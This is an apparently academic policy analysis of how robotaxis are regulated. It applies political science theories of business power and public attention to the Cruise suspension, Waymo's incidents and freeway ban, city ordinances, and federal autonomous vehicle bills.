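*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) studies one such subject, the rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of the target's managers. Takeovers can lead to layoffs, but the public rarely follows the rules that govern them, so political parties mostly leave the subject alone. Managers' organisations then get the rules they want, relying on their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference much more than on campaign donations. The chapter *Business Power and Democratic Politics* summarises the finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

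If this applies to AI, a company could lose a public fight over whether its product may operate and still win the later argument about what data it must report. Officials who write reporting rules need engineering knowledge, and many of the people who have it work for the industry. If the industry got the rules it wanted, that would not be enough to show regulatory capture, because those rules may also be good ones.

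Culpepper qualifies this pattern in a later article. Populist politicians attack experts and elites, which makes it harder to keep deferring to business, and Swiss business associations lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay even when they were united. But populist politics does not threaten every company equally. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks while keeping its arrangements with German carmakers, whose investment the economy relied on. A government that sees an industry as essential to growth may protect it even when the public is angry and paying attention.

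### How attention rises and falls

In a 1972 article, *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". At first, only experts and a few interest groups care about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which demands a solution and expects one soon. Enthusiasm cools as people learn what the solution would cost and who benefits from the existing arrangement, and eventually another problem replaces this one in the news. Downs thought the cycle most likely where a problem hurts a minority and the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful few.

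Downs observed that agencies and programmes created at the height of public concern often survive after interest fades. American governments have also tended to create and reorganise agencies during or just after such peaks. Opponents of a technology therefore have a short period in which to obtain a lasting institution, which may be worth much more to them than a temporary order. A weakness of Downs's theory is that it doesn't specify how long any stage of the cycle lasts, so almost any decline in attention can be made to fit.

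Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that a small group of officials, companies and experts can control a policy for decades, as long as the public views the policy favourably. Critics end that control by changing the policy's image and by taking the issue to another institution, such as a court or a different committee. Each step makes the other easier, so a policy that barely changed for years can change quickly.

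In the 1950s, American nuclear power had a reputation for cheap, clean progress, and one agency and one congressional committee largely ran it. From the late 1960s, critics drew attention to its dangers and involved courts, state governments and other parts of Congress. Orders for new reactors collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Rising construction costs and slower growth in electricity demand also reduced orders, so the case does not isolate the effect of politics. It does show that a famous accident can come after the turning point people later attribute to it.

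### The public as a thermostat

Rules can themselves reduce the demand for rules. In *The Public as Thermostat*, Wlezien (1995) proposed that people mostly know whether they want more or less of a policy than they have. If P* is the amount the public would like and P is the amount it gets, the demand for more is

R = P* − P

R falls when P rises, even if nobody's ideal has changed, just as a thermostat stops calling for heat once the room is warm.

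Wlezien tested this on American public spending, using surveys that asked whether the government spent too much or too little. He measured demand as the percentage answering "too little" minus the percentage answering "too much". Between 1977 and 1991, a 1% increase in the money Congress approved for defence reduced that measure by about 2.7 points. The effect for social programmes was much smaller, about 0.18 points, and people reacted more to social spending as a whole than to individual programmes. The model did not work reliably for crime, foreign aid or space exploration, which the public seems to learn less about.

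Wlezien did not study regulation, but the same reasoning suggests that support for stricter AI rules should fall once a government visibly introduces some. In the study, people responded to the government's decision to approve money but had no separate response to what it later spent. If regulation works similarly, passing a law might satisfy the public even if no one enforces it, and later cutting the number of inspectors might not revive demand for stricter rules.

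But the thermostatic model may not apply to AI at all. Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* that on many issues people take their cue from which party is in power. On fewer issues, opinion divides along lines unrelated to party, so knowing which party is in power doesn't help them. If AI is one of these issues, people may go on asking for more regulation for years without knowing how much they already have.

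### How satisfied users protect a company

Companies can also win defenders among voters. Culpepper and Thelen use the term "platform power" for the political advantage of a large company whose service people rely on every day. Politicians hesitate to regulate such a company because they fear its users more than its lobbyists. In American cities, Uber presented itself as defending consumers against taxi monopolies, and when it faced the threat of regulation, it often added a button to its app that sent users' objections to the city government.

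This protection fails when people start to think as citizens instead of consumers. In Denmark, Uber's opponents focused on tax evasion by drivers. The country's largest union paid for comic videos about the damage to the welfare state. The videos received 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people, and the campaign succeeded. The protection also fails when a company's interests visibly conflict with those of its users. After the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' personal data, California passed a privacy law within a week of its drafting.

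The users must also be able to vote for the officials concerned. Uber's riders mostly live in the cities where they ride, while Airbnb's guests come from elsewhere. Culpepper and Thelen think this helps to explain why many cities regulated Airbnb more strictly. They expect courts and independent regulators to be harder to sway than elected officials. In 2015, Facebook spent $45 million in India publicizing Free Basics, a free but limited internet service, and urged people to support it in a regulator's consultation. The regulator complained that Facebook was turning the consultation into a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll", and ruled against the service. The phenomenon is recent and these cases were chosen to illustrate it, so they do not show how often users protect a company from regulation.

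Culpepper and Thelen do not discuss robotaxis, but their argument implies that the cars have only weak protection from regulation so far. Most riders are probably local voters, which helps, but they are few and can usually call an Uber instead. A robotaxi company also has no drivers to bring to a hearing, while the drivers it might replace have a strong reason to attend. After a crash, people are likely to react as pedestrians and parents, and most of them have never been customers.

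This protection should grow with the number of regular riders, so similar accidents should bring milder responses in cities where more people depend on the service. Police facial recognition and welfare software have no paying customers to defend them, though crime victims and taxpayers may.

### What the theories predict

The theories lead to different expectations about a system that reached the public without its consent.

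| Theory | Expected outcome | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Downs's attention cycle | A burst of restrictions after an alarming event, then neglect, though new agencies may survive | Public attention stays high for years |
| Culpepper's quiet politics | Industry prevails on obscure rules, possibly through capture, and loses more often on prominent ones | Strict technical rules that industry opposed and few people noticed |
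| Baumgartner and Jones's sudden change | Years of permissiveness, then an abrupt ban or a new regulator | Oversight tightens in small, regular steps |
| Wlezien's thermostat | Demand for rules falls once they appear, which leaves room for slow weakening | Demand stays the same or rises after visible new rules |
| Gilens and Page's elite influence | A permissive rule survives majority opposition unless affluent people or organised groups want it changed | Average citizens obtain a ban that both of those groups oppose |
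| Culpepper and Thelen's platform power | Services with many local users escape bans | A lasting ban on a service that many local voters use |

Several theories could explain the same event. Suppose a city bans police facial recognition and repeals the ban three years later. Downs would expect news coverage to have faded before the repeal. Wlezien would expect fewer residents to have wanted further restrictions once the ban was in place. Baumgartner and Jones would look for a new image of the technology, perhaps after a rise in crime, or for a different institution taking over the decision. The date of the repeal alone doesn't show which theory is right, so the history of each ban has to include how coverage, opinion and jurisdiction changed between the ban and its repeal.

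## Suspension after an accident: robotaxis in California

A robotaxi company in California needs permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use public roads. It issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means offering the cars to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. Its rules build on the DMV's permits, as it explains in a decision on Waymo's service (CPUC, 2026). Either agency can therefore keep a robotaxi service off the streets, but cities do not have that power.

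On 10 August 2023, the CPUC voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city had asked the commission to make the cars meet safety requirements first, according to *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (San Francisco City Attorney, 2023). The city's fire chief had complained that driverless cars kept getting in the way of emergency crews. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed to the DMV's request to halve its San Francisco fleet during an investigation.

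### The collision and the briefings

At about 9.30 pm on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck a woman who was crossing a downtown street against a red light, throwing her in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision. The car was programmed to pull out of traffic after such a collision, so it drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres) with the woman underneath.

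The fullest account of what followed comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors (GM), hired to investigate. Its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC, draws on more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 current and former employees and contractors, but the lawyers did not interview any regulators.

Early news stories blamed the Cruise car for the whole accident and left out the Nissan. Cruise's executives became preoccupied with correcting the stories, and one wrote that the company was "under siege". They showed journalists a 21-second video that ended just before the Cruise car hit the woman. By the next morning, more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging, including some who were about to brief officials. The briefers planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, and to discuss it only if someone asked.

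At the morning briefings for the DMV and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, nobody asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath it. The lawyers think a poor internet connection probably interrupted the video. That afternoon the connection worked, and officials from San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments saw the whole video up to half a dozen times. One of them asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise's staff confirmed that it was.

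The California DMV (2023) stated in its suspension order that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the later movement only from another government agency. The DMV received the full video on 13 October. Quinn Emanuel could not establish which video the DMV had seen, but concluded that Cruise had tried to show the full video and had not intended to mislead regulators.

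That conclusion depends heavily on what Cruise's own staff wrote and remembered. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the law professor Smith (2024) also notes that the lawyers, whose clients included GM, disclosed almost nothing about GM's part in the affair. He considers it clear that Cruise misled the public and at some point began doing so intentionally. The lawyers' finding looks too generous now that Cruise has admitted to federal prosecutors, in November 2024, that it gave NHTSA a false report about the collision.

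### Why the DMV could act within weeks

On 24 October 2023, 22 days after the collision, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. The order took effect at once and had no end date. Cruise could demand a hearing, but the suspension would continue in the meantime, and police could impound any car Cruise kept operating without a driver. To get its permits back, Cruise had to satisfy the DMV that it had corrected the problems.

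The DMV could order the suspension without the CPUC's agreement, a court ruling or a new law. The order applied to one company, which controlled its whole fleet and could take the cars off the road. Passengers could still take a Waymo or an Uber, so they lost very little.

The CPUC had much the same evidence as the DMV but moved far more slowly, because it had to hear Cruise's objections before it could impose a penalty. The DMV could suspend first and hear objections afterwards. On 1 December the CPUC ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be punished for withholding information. Cruise offered $75,000 in January 2024, and the commission approved a settlement of $112,500 in June.

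The fines were also trivial compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise. They totaled about $2.1 million, including $1.5 million imposed by NHTSA in September 2024 and $500,000 from the criminal case that November. Losing the permits did much more damage. Within days, Cruise paused driverless operations across the country, and it then recalled 950 cars to correct the software. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and in December the company cut 24% of its staff.

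On 10 December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing the time and money the business would need and growing competition. California had not banned Cruise, which could still have applied to return. But Cruise had spent 14 months without a driverless service in its home city while Waymo expanded there, so the suspension had helped to create the competition that GM cited.

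### Injury, concealment or opposition

The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds for the suspension. The DMV found that the cars were not safe for public use and that the risk required an immediate stop. The other two grounds concerned disclosure. The DMV found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information and that its omissions had created an unreasonable risk, because the DMV could not properly assess the cars with incomplete information. None of the grounds mentioned the city's objections or public opinion.

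The sequence of events is better evidence of the DMV's motives than its official reasons, which can leave out political ones. The DMV had the full video by 13 October but did not suspend Cruise for another 11 days. At a meeting on 16 October, DMV and highway patrol officials accused the company of having misled them. According to a Cruise employee's message, a DMV official indicated that same evening that the department wanted to close the matter before moving on to Cruise's plans for a larger fleet. If so, the DMV was still prepared to consider expansion two months after San Francisco lost the CPUC vote, so the city's opposition is unlikely to have driven the department's decisions. A week after the meeting, a consultant warned Cruise that the department was angry because it believed it had not seen the full video.

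Cruise's concealment of the dragging probably led the DMV to impose a full suspension instead of a limited restriction. The DMV's rules might have justified a suspension on safety grounds alone, but Cruise had a software correction ready by early November. If the company had described the dragging on the first morning, the DMV might well have only required a smaller fleet until the correction was in place, as it had after the collision with the fire engine.

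Public opposition may still have contributed indirectly to the DMV's decision by encouraging the behaviour that prompted it. Cruise's executives were trying to expand in a city where they felt surrounded by enemies. One complained that a city transport official was "only capable of looking for fault on us". That fear helps to explain why they were so determined to prove that the Nissan had caused the accident, and so careless about reporting what their own car did next.

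An earlier accident shows that a suspension can happen without prior opposition. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's safety driver was looking at a phone. Eight days later, Governor Doug Ducey, who had welcomed Uber to the state, suspended its tests there. Waymo kept operating in Arizona and launched a paid service in the Phoenix area that December.

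| Incident | Harm | Alleged concealment | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, March 2018 | A death | No | Arizona suspended the company's tests after 8 days |
| Cruise, October 2023 | A serious injury | Yes | California suspended its driverless permits after 22 days |
| Waymo, January 2026 | Minor injuries to a child | No | Federal investigation, but no suspension |
| Waymo, November 2026 | None reported | No | California barred its driverless cars from freeways within a week |

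The four incidents suggest that severe harm or concealment leads to a full suspension and that a repeated fault can lead to a partial one, though four cases are too few to prove a rule. Public distrust predicts the outcome much less well. Waymo kept its permits in 2023, although it operated in the same city as Cruise, under the same CPUC decision and with the same residents objecting.

After both the Uber and Cruise crashes, officials withdrew permission quickly, but the programme's owner decided to give it up much later. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh nine months after its crash and sold its self-driving division at the end of 2020. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) therefore oversimplifies Uber's case when it says that the crashes were enough to shut down both companies' programmes.

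### Waymo's growth and its own incidents

On the day Cruise was suspended, San Francisco's City Attorney again called on the CPUC to reverse its August vote, but the commission left it in place and Waymo kept expanding. Waymo's driverless mileage in the city rose from 70,000 miles in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024, according to company figures that Teoh and colleagues cite. In November 2025, the DMV extended Waymo's permitted area, which had mostly consisted of the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and Los Angeles (CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*). The CPUC approved a wider passenger service in August 2026.

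Waymo then had problems of its own. Rogelberg recounts that in December 2025, its cars blocked streets in San Francisco when a power cut put out the traffic lights, and the company temporarily suspended its service. The following month, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo cars also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, and that the head of NHTSA told self-driving companies to keep their cars from obstructing emergency crews.

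The most serious regulatory trouble came from freeway roadworks. In mid-April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones. On 18 May, seven did something similar in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the next day the company stopped all its freeway driving (The American Bazaar (2026)). Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June, its sixth recall according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, which counts 13 such incidents in federal records.

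Waymo had imposed the May pause on itself, so it could decide when to end it, and it returned to freeways later in the year. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 south of San Francisco. A day later, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. A video of the encounter spread widely online (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

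On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, for both deployment and testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). The DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said earlier corrective measures had not stopped the cars entering construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that there was no collision on Route 101 and nobody was hurt. Waymo cannot return to the freeways until it shows the DMV that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles reliably. It also took its driverless cars off freeways in other states, where the DMV has no authority, much as Cruise had paused everywhere in 2023.

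The suspension is partial, and Waymo's service on ordinary streets continues. The simplest explanation is that the faults occurred on freeways and Waymo was not accused of hiding them. Dependence on the company may also matter. A California State Assembly paper with figures to November 2025 describes Waymo as the only self-driving company with a deployment permit. When the DMV suspended Cruise, passengers could switch to Waymo, but a full suspension of Waymo would leave well over a million rides a month to human drivers. Culpepper and Thelen's theory of platform power predicts that officials would hesitate to do that. The freeway order is consistent with both their theory and a decision based only on safety.

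California has also changed its rules since 2023. A 2024 state law, known as AB 1777, and DMV regulations announced in April 2026 let emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area. The fleet has two minutes to leave or turn away, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, and police can cite a driverless car. The DMV can restrict a permit as well as suspend it for violations, and companies must report more data (Sierra Daily News). These rules address the fire chief's complaint, but they came after nearly three years of expansion.

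The California DMV changed its draft wording on emergency zones after commenters objected that it went beyond AB 1777, according to the agency's published reasons for the regulations. The industry's trade association welcomed the final regulations as a "clear, workable path" to deployment. Meanwhile, the CPUC opened its own review of robotaxi rules in August 2025 and was still questioning the industry in January 2026, as a filing by Waymo (2026) shows.

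### Whether the distrust is mistaken

If robotaxis crash much less often than human drivers, officials who keep them off the road may cause more injuries than they prevent. The best independent evidence comes from Teoh and colleagues' July 2026 study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers.

Robotaxis are hard to compare with human drivers because their crashes are reported differently. Until 2025, self-driving companies had to tell NHTSA about almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park. Human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore took the companies' reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They excluded those that happened off public roads, were not really crashes, or occurred when a person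 was driving. They read the remaining 736 descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% met or might have met that standard.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or roughly 1.3 per million miles. The researchers compared this rate with police records and mileage for human drivers in the same urban areas and found that Waymo's was 68% lower, which implies a human rate of about four per million miles. The count of 64 could easily have been a quarter higher by chance, but Waymo's rate would still have been less than half the human rate. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than that of human drivers.

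The results varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher, but it had driven relatively little there. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent crash reporting may explain the smaller difference in San Francisco.

There are several reasons not to apply these figures too widely:

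- **Freeways.** The study excluded them because Waymo did not then use them without a driver. They account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and they are where the DMV has now stopped Waymo.
- **Empty cars.** A car with nobody inside has fewer people to injure, which lowers Waymo's injury rate. Empty trips also add miles. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, its 68% advantage per mile would shrink to about 36% per mile with a passenger, compared with a private car that always carries someone. A comparison with human taxis, which also drive around empty, would be more favourable.
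- **Deaths.** American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so nobody could expect 50 million miles to show whether robotaxis kill fewer people.
- **Other companies.** Cruise had 50 crashes that met the researchers' standard, but it did not publish the mileage they needed to calculate a rate. Waymo's good record therefore cannot show that the DMV was wrong to suspend Cruise.

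The study also counts only crashes, so its results leave out a car that blocks a fire engine or passes a stopped school bus without touching anything. They would also leave out the incidents that led to the freeway order.

Even so, a reduction this large should change the minds of some people who told YouGov that driverless cars would increase deaths and injuries. The evidence strongly suggests that Waymo's cars reduce injuries on city streets. A city that refused the service would probably have more crashes as a result, and its residents should know that when they decide.

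It doesn't follow that they have to accept it. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while tolerating the deaths that human drivers cause (GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*). Streetsblog USA objects that human drivers are far too low a standard. Smith points out that other rich countries have made their roads much safer than America's, so a city that wants fewer deaths has options besides robotaxis. Crash statistics can inform a choice between these options, but they can't show which one residents would prefer, or how much weight to give to drivers' jobs and the traffic that empty cars add.

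Smith also objects to Cruise and journalists talking about "rebuilding" public trust, because this implies that Cruise had it to begin with and confuses being trusted with being trustworthy. The IIHS study can help people judge whether Waymo deserves their trust, but only because Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage. No federal rule requires robotaxi companies to publish it, and residents cannot make the same comparison for a company that doesn't.

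## Local limits on robotaxis and the governments that overrule them

Robotaxi companies did not need a permit from San Francisco, so in 2023 the city took its objections to state agencies. For an ordinary taxi, the federal government sets vehicle safety standards, the state licenses the driver, and the city usually licenses the taxi business and manages the streets. Self-driving software disrupts this division because the driver's competence, which states have always tested, now depends on how a company designed the car.

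| | Ordinary taxi | Robotaxi in California |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Federal safety standards | Federal safety standards |
| Driver | State driving licence | DMV permit for the company |
| Taxi service | Usually a city licence | CPUC permit |
| Street | Mostly the city | Mostly the city, but it cannot set conditions for robotaxis |

Rubio-Cornejo (2025), who runs the Los Angeles transport department, describes in *Laws and Regulations Governing the Use of Autonomous Vehicles* how little control the city has over robotaxis. The city uses a data-sharing system to regulate taxis, but it cannot make robotaxi companies join. It tells Waymo which roads are closed and asks it to avoid certain areas, but cannot confirm that the company fully complies. Airports have more power than the city because they can set terms for any commercial vehicle that picks up passengers there.

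A 2024 bill, SB 915, would have let California cities with more than 250,000 people write their own robotaxi rules, but the senator who introduced it withdrew it. The same senator's narrower 2026 bill, SB 1246, would give cities money and information, but the state would still decide whether robotaxis could operate. According to a resolution by the City of Los Angeles (2026), a company would pay the local government up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructed an emergency operation.

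### Minneapolis

When Waymo began testing in Minneapolis in November 2025, before it carried paying passengers there, council member Jason Chavez said he would support a rule requiring a human in every car, according to Axios' *Waymo debuts in Minneapolis* (2025). Waymo had recently hired several lobbyists at the state capitol.

The Minnesota legislature then considered two opposite approaches. A Republican bill would have prepared the state for self-driving cars and barred local governments from setting their own limits or fees, according to Mass Transit's *Bill to smooth arrival of Waymo, other self-driving vehicles hits early Capitol*. Labour groups and some Democrats wanted a temporary ban. Legislators from both parties agreed the state needed rules but disagreed about safety and the local economy, and they passed nothing.

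In June 2026, Minneapolis council members announced an ordinance on robotaxis alongside unions and rideshare drivers. The final version required each car, from October 2027, to carry a human safety monitor who had a driving licence and was paid at least the minimum wage. MPR News' *Waymo robotaxi regulation up for Minneapolis City Council vote* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether the city had the legal authority to do this.

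Supporters of the ordinance argued that thousands of drivers could lose their work without it. Waymo said it went too far and would limit the company's ability to operate in the city. Mayor Jacob Frey's spokesperson called it "a back door ban" that would tempt the state to preempt the city.

Frey was probably right that requiring a paid monitor would work as a ban. A robotaxi company hopes to save money by not paying drivers. Paying a monitor would remove most of that saving, and the company would still have to pay for the sensors and software.

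The monitor's effect on safety is harder to judge. The safety driver in Uber's fatal Tempe crash was looking at a phone, so a person with little to do may be a poor safeguard against crashes. But someone on board could move a car that had stopped in front of a fire engine.

The Minneapolis City Council approved its robotaxi ordinance on 1 October 2026, and Mayor Frey announced his veto the next day (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). On 15 October the council tried to override him but failed, with a 7–5 vote that was two short of the nine it needed. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026) says supporters plan to try again. That same week, neighbouring St Paul ordered a study of possible rules.

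Voters had elected both the council and the mayor, so the decision was made by the city's own representatives rather than a distant government. Still, the possibility of state preemption gave Frey a reason to reject the ordinance, although the state had passed no such law. Waymo's position did not change. No state law barred driverless taxis from Minneapolis, even though nobody had voted to allow them there.

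### New York, San Diego and Boston

A similar deadlock kept robotaxis out of New York. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul's budget included a plan to let companies apply to run commercial robotaxi pilots outside New York City without a human operator in the car. She withdrew the plan on 19 February. Her office said that "the support was not there", according to Reuters' *New York Governor Hochul pulls robotaxi pilot expansion proposal* (2026).

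Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026) attributes New York's reversal of its plans to allow robotaxis to pushback from legislators and unions. Waymo had reportedly spent about $1.8 million lobbying in the state since 2019 (SiliconANGLE, *New York reverses plans to allow robotaxis in major blow to Waymo*, 2026). A trial of eight Waymo cars in New York City lapsed on 31 March. In *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype*, Zipper (2026) saw no eagerness from the mayor to revive it.

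Opponents in New York only had to block a rule change, while those in Minneapolis had to get one passed. Unions led the opposition in both places, so the difference in outcome probably had more to do with existing law than with public opinion. This fits Gilens and Page's finding that even popular policy changes usually fail.

In San Diego, even united local opposition could do little to stop robotaxis because the state issues the permits. In January 2026, the board of the city's public transport agency recommended asking the state to restore local control and "the right of communities to vote" on robotaxis, according to the Times of San Diego (2026). It also planned formal protests to the DMV and the CPUC. Waymo still opened to the public in the city that September.

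On 14 September, San Diego's city council unanimously passed a nonbinding resolution urging the state to let cities decide "if and how" driverless cars operate, in the words of Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). Murga's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026) reports that local transport officials renewed their request in November, after the DMV's freeway order and an incident at a trolley station. The DMV had taken Waymo off the freeways within a week, using a power that San Diego had been requesting for most of a year.

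Boston's councillors objected even to Waymo's preparations. One complained that the company was mapping the streets "without having a community process beforehand" (Understanding AI, *Unions want to ban driverless taxis*). A proposed ordinance would have banned driverless services until the city had studied their effect on drivers' jobs, and required a human operator after that (Bloomberg, *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo*, 2025). A Waymo spokesperson said Boston would be banning the cars "based entirely on vibes". The council postponed its vote, according to The Daily Upside.

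### Safety or jobs

Opponents usually mention both safety and jobs in their speeches, so their demands are better evidence of what they want most. In Atlanta, a drivers' union asked the city in August 2026 for a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride to pay for training and grants for displaced workers (Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026)), which addresses job losses but would not prevent crashes.

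| Demand | Would it make streets safer? | Would it protect drivers' income? |
|---|---|---|
| Paid monitor in each car (Minneapolis) | Possibly | Yes |
| Employment study before launch (Boston) | No | By delaying competition |
| Fee on each ride (Atlanta) | No | Partly |
| Fines for obstructing emergency crews (Los Angeles) | Yes | No |
| Local vote on the service (San Diego) | Depends on the vote | Depends on the vote |

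Jobs appear to be the main concern of the organised opposition. The leading San Diego campaigner, council member Sean Elo-Rivera, said his "chief concern" was people who support their families by driving, according to OB Rag's *Roadblocks Mount to Waymo Coming to San Diego* (2025). In Minnesota, a union chapter organising rideshare drivers opposed legalising driverless cars even before Waymo announced its plans there, according to Axios' *Debate over driverless cars heats up at Minnesota's Capitol* (2026).

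Unions also raise safety. The Teamsters (2024), which represents many drivers, praised San Francisco for supporting SB 915 as a way "to prioritize public safety". In the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Driverless taxis in Minneapolis*, the head of Minnesota's Uber and Lyft drivers' association asked for evidence that the cars are safe and for a promise that drivers "won't be left behind".

San Diego's Accessibility Advisory Board warned in *Ensuring Equitable and Accessible Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles in San Diego* (2026) that Waymo might worsen transport inequities for disabled and older people. The vice president of Minneapolis's council said the city should not allow companies to experiment on its residents, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Some Minneapolis City Council members want to stop Waymo driverless cars*. This second objection is about consent, so a good safety record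 elsewhere does not fully answer it.

The wider public also has concerns besides crashes. In YouGov's May 2026 survey, 51% opposed driverless taxis in their own town, but only 34% expected driverless cars to increase deaths and injuries, so at least a third of opponents did not expect such an increase.

Opposition motivated by jobs is just as legitimate. Drivers are among the people a robotaxi service affects most, and under Beetham's test, a person's motive for agreeing or refusing is irrelevant. But the motive does affect what kind of settlement might work. A better crash record is unlikely to persuade drivers. A fund like Atlanta's might satisfy them, but residents who worry about blocked fire engines could then be left without an organised ally.

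### The federal bills

Congress could take the decision away from states as well as cities. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require manufacturers to prepare a "safety case", a structured argument that a driving system is safe. Federal officials could ask to see it, but nobody would have to approve it before the cars went on the road, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A state or city could not then prohibit the manufacturer from selling the vehicle or introducing it into interstate commerce.

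*Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (Bilirakis, 2026), offered in February, preserves state and local traffic laws, vehicle registration, insurance rules and congestion management. It also preserves authority over how vehicles operate, if that authority is "unrelated to the design, construction, or performance" of the driving system.

A court would have to decide whether a rule like Minneapolis's fits that exception. The city might do better to defend its monitor as job protection, because a safety defence would concern the system's performance. Sidley thinks an earlier draft with similar wording left room for states to revoke an existing operating licence, so the DMV might keep its power to suspend a company.

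The DMV could lose information, though, because the bill would stop states from requiring manufacturers to report serious crashes to state agencies. Companies would instead report to the federal government, generally within 30 days, and state agencies could get the data from there. California suspended Cruise 22 days after its collision, so on that timetable the DMV might have had to act before the federal report arrived.

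In another respect, the bill would improve oversight by requiring companies to report their driverless mileage every quarter for at least five years. If the government published those figures, residents could compare crash rates for companies that do not release their mileage voluntarily.

A House subcommittee advanced the bill 12 to 11 on 10 February 2026, with every Democrat opposed (Legis1, *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*, 2026). Debbie Dingell, its Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it, though she still expected the parties to agree on a law eventually (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). Versions from 2017 and 2021 had already failed. In June, the full committee still had no bipartisan agreement, and its leaders hoped to attach the bill to a larger transport funding package.

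### Driverless trucks

That package, the BUILD America 250 Act, already has rules for driverless trucks. A House committee approved it 62 to 2 in May. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, explain that the bill would require a safety case showing that a driverless truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. It would also confirm that the existing federal preemption of state truck safety laws covers driverless trucks.

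The bill would require a human operator on board when a commercial vehicle carries mainly children or certain hazardous materials, which lends some support to the idea of a human monitor. Minneapolis went further and demanded one for every ride.

Labour representatives would sit on the committee advising on the new rules, and the bill would fund training for workers. Those provisions may help explain why the bill attracted much more Democratic support than the car bill, but it also pays for roads and railways across the country, which makes it hard to oppose.

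The transportation bill had not become law by mid-November 2026. *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reports that campaigners urged the Democrats to start again after their gains in the midterms, but Rick Larsen, the committee's likely next chair, said he would not. States have meanwhile been writing their own rules, and *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes public wariness, pushback and litigation. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill to require a human safety driver in heavy self-driving trucks, but the governor vetoed it.

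### What uniform rules gain and lose

The argument for national rules is much stronger for trucks than for robotaxis. A truck may cross several states in a day, and it can't easily pick up a human operator at the border of each state that requires one. A robotaxi usually stays within one urban area, and the company running it already limits where it can go. Brake or sensor requirements that varied from place to place would be expensive for both trucking and taxi companies, but a city's refusal to admit a taxi service doesn't force anyone to redesign the car.

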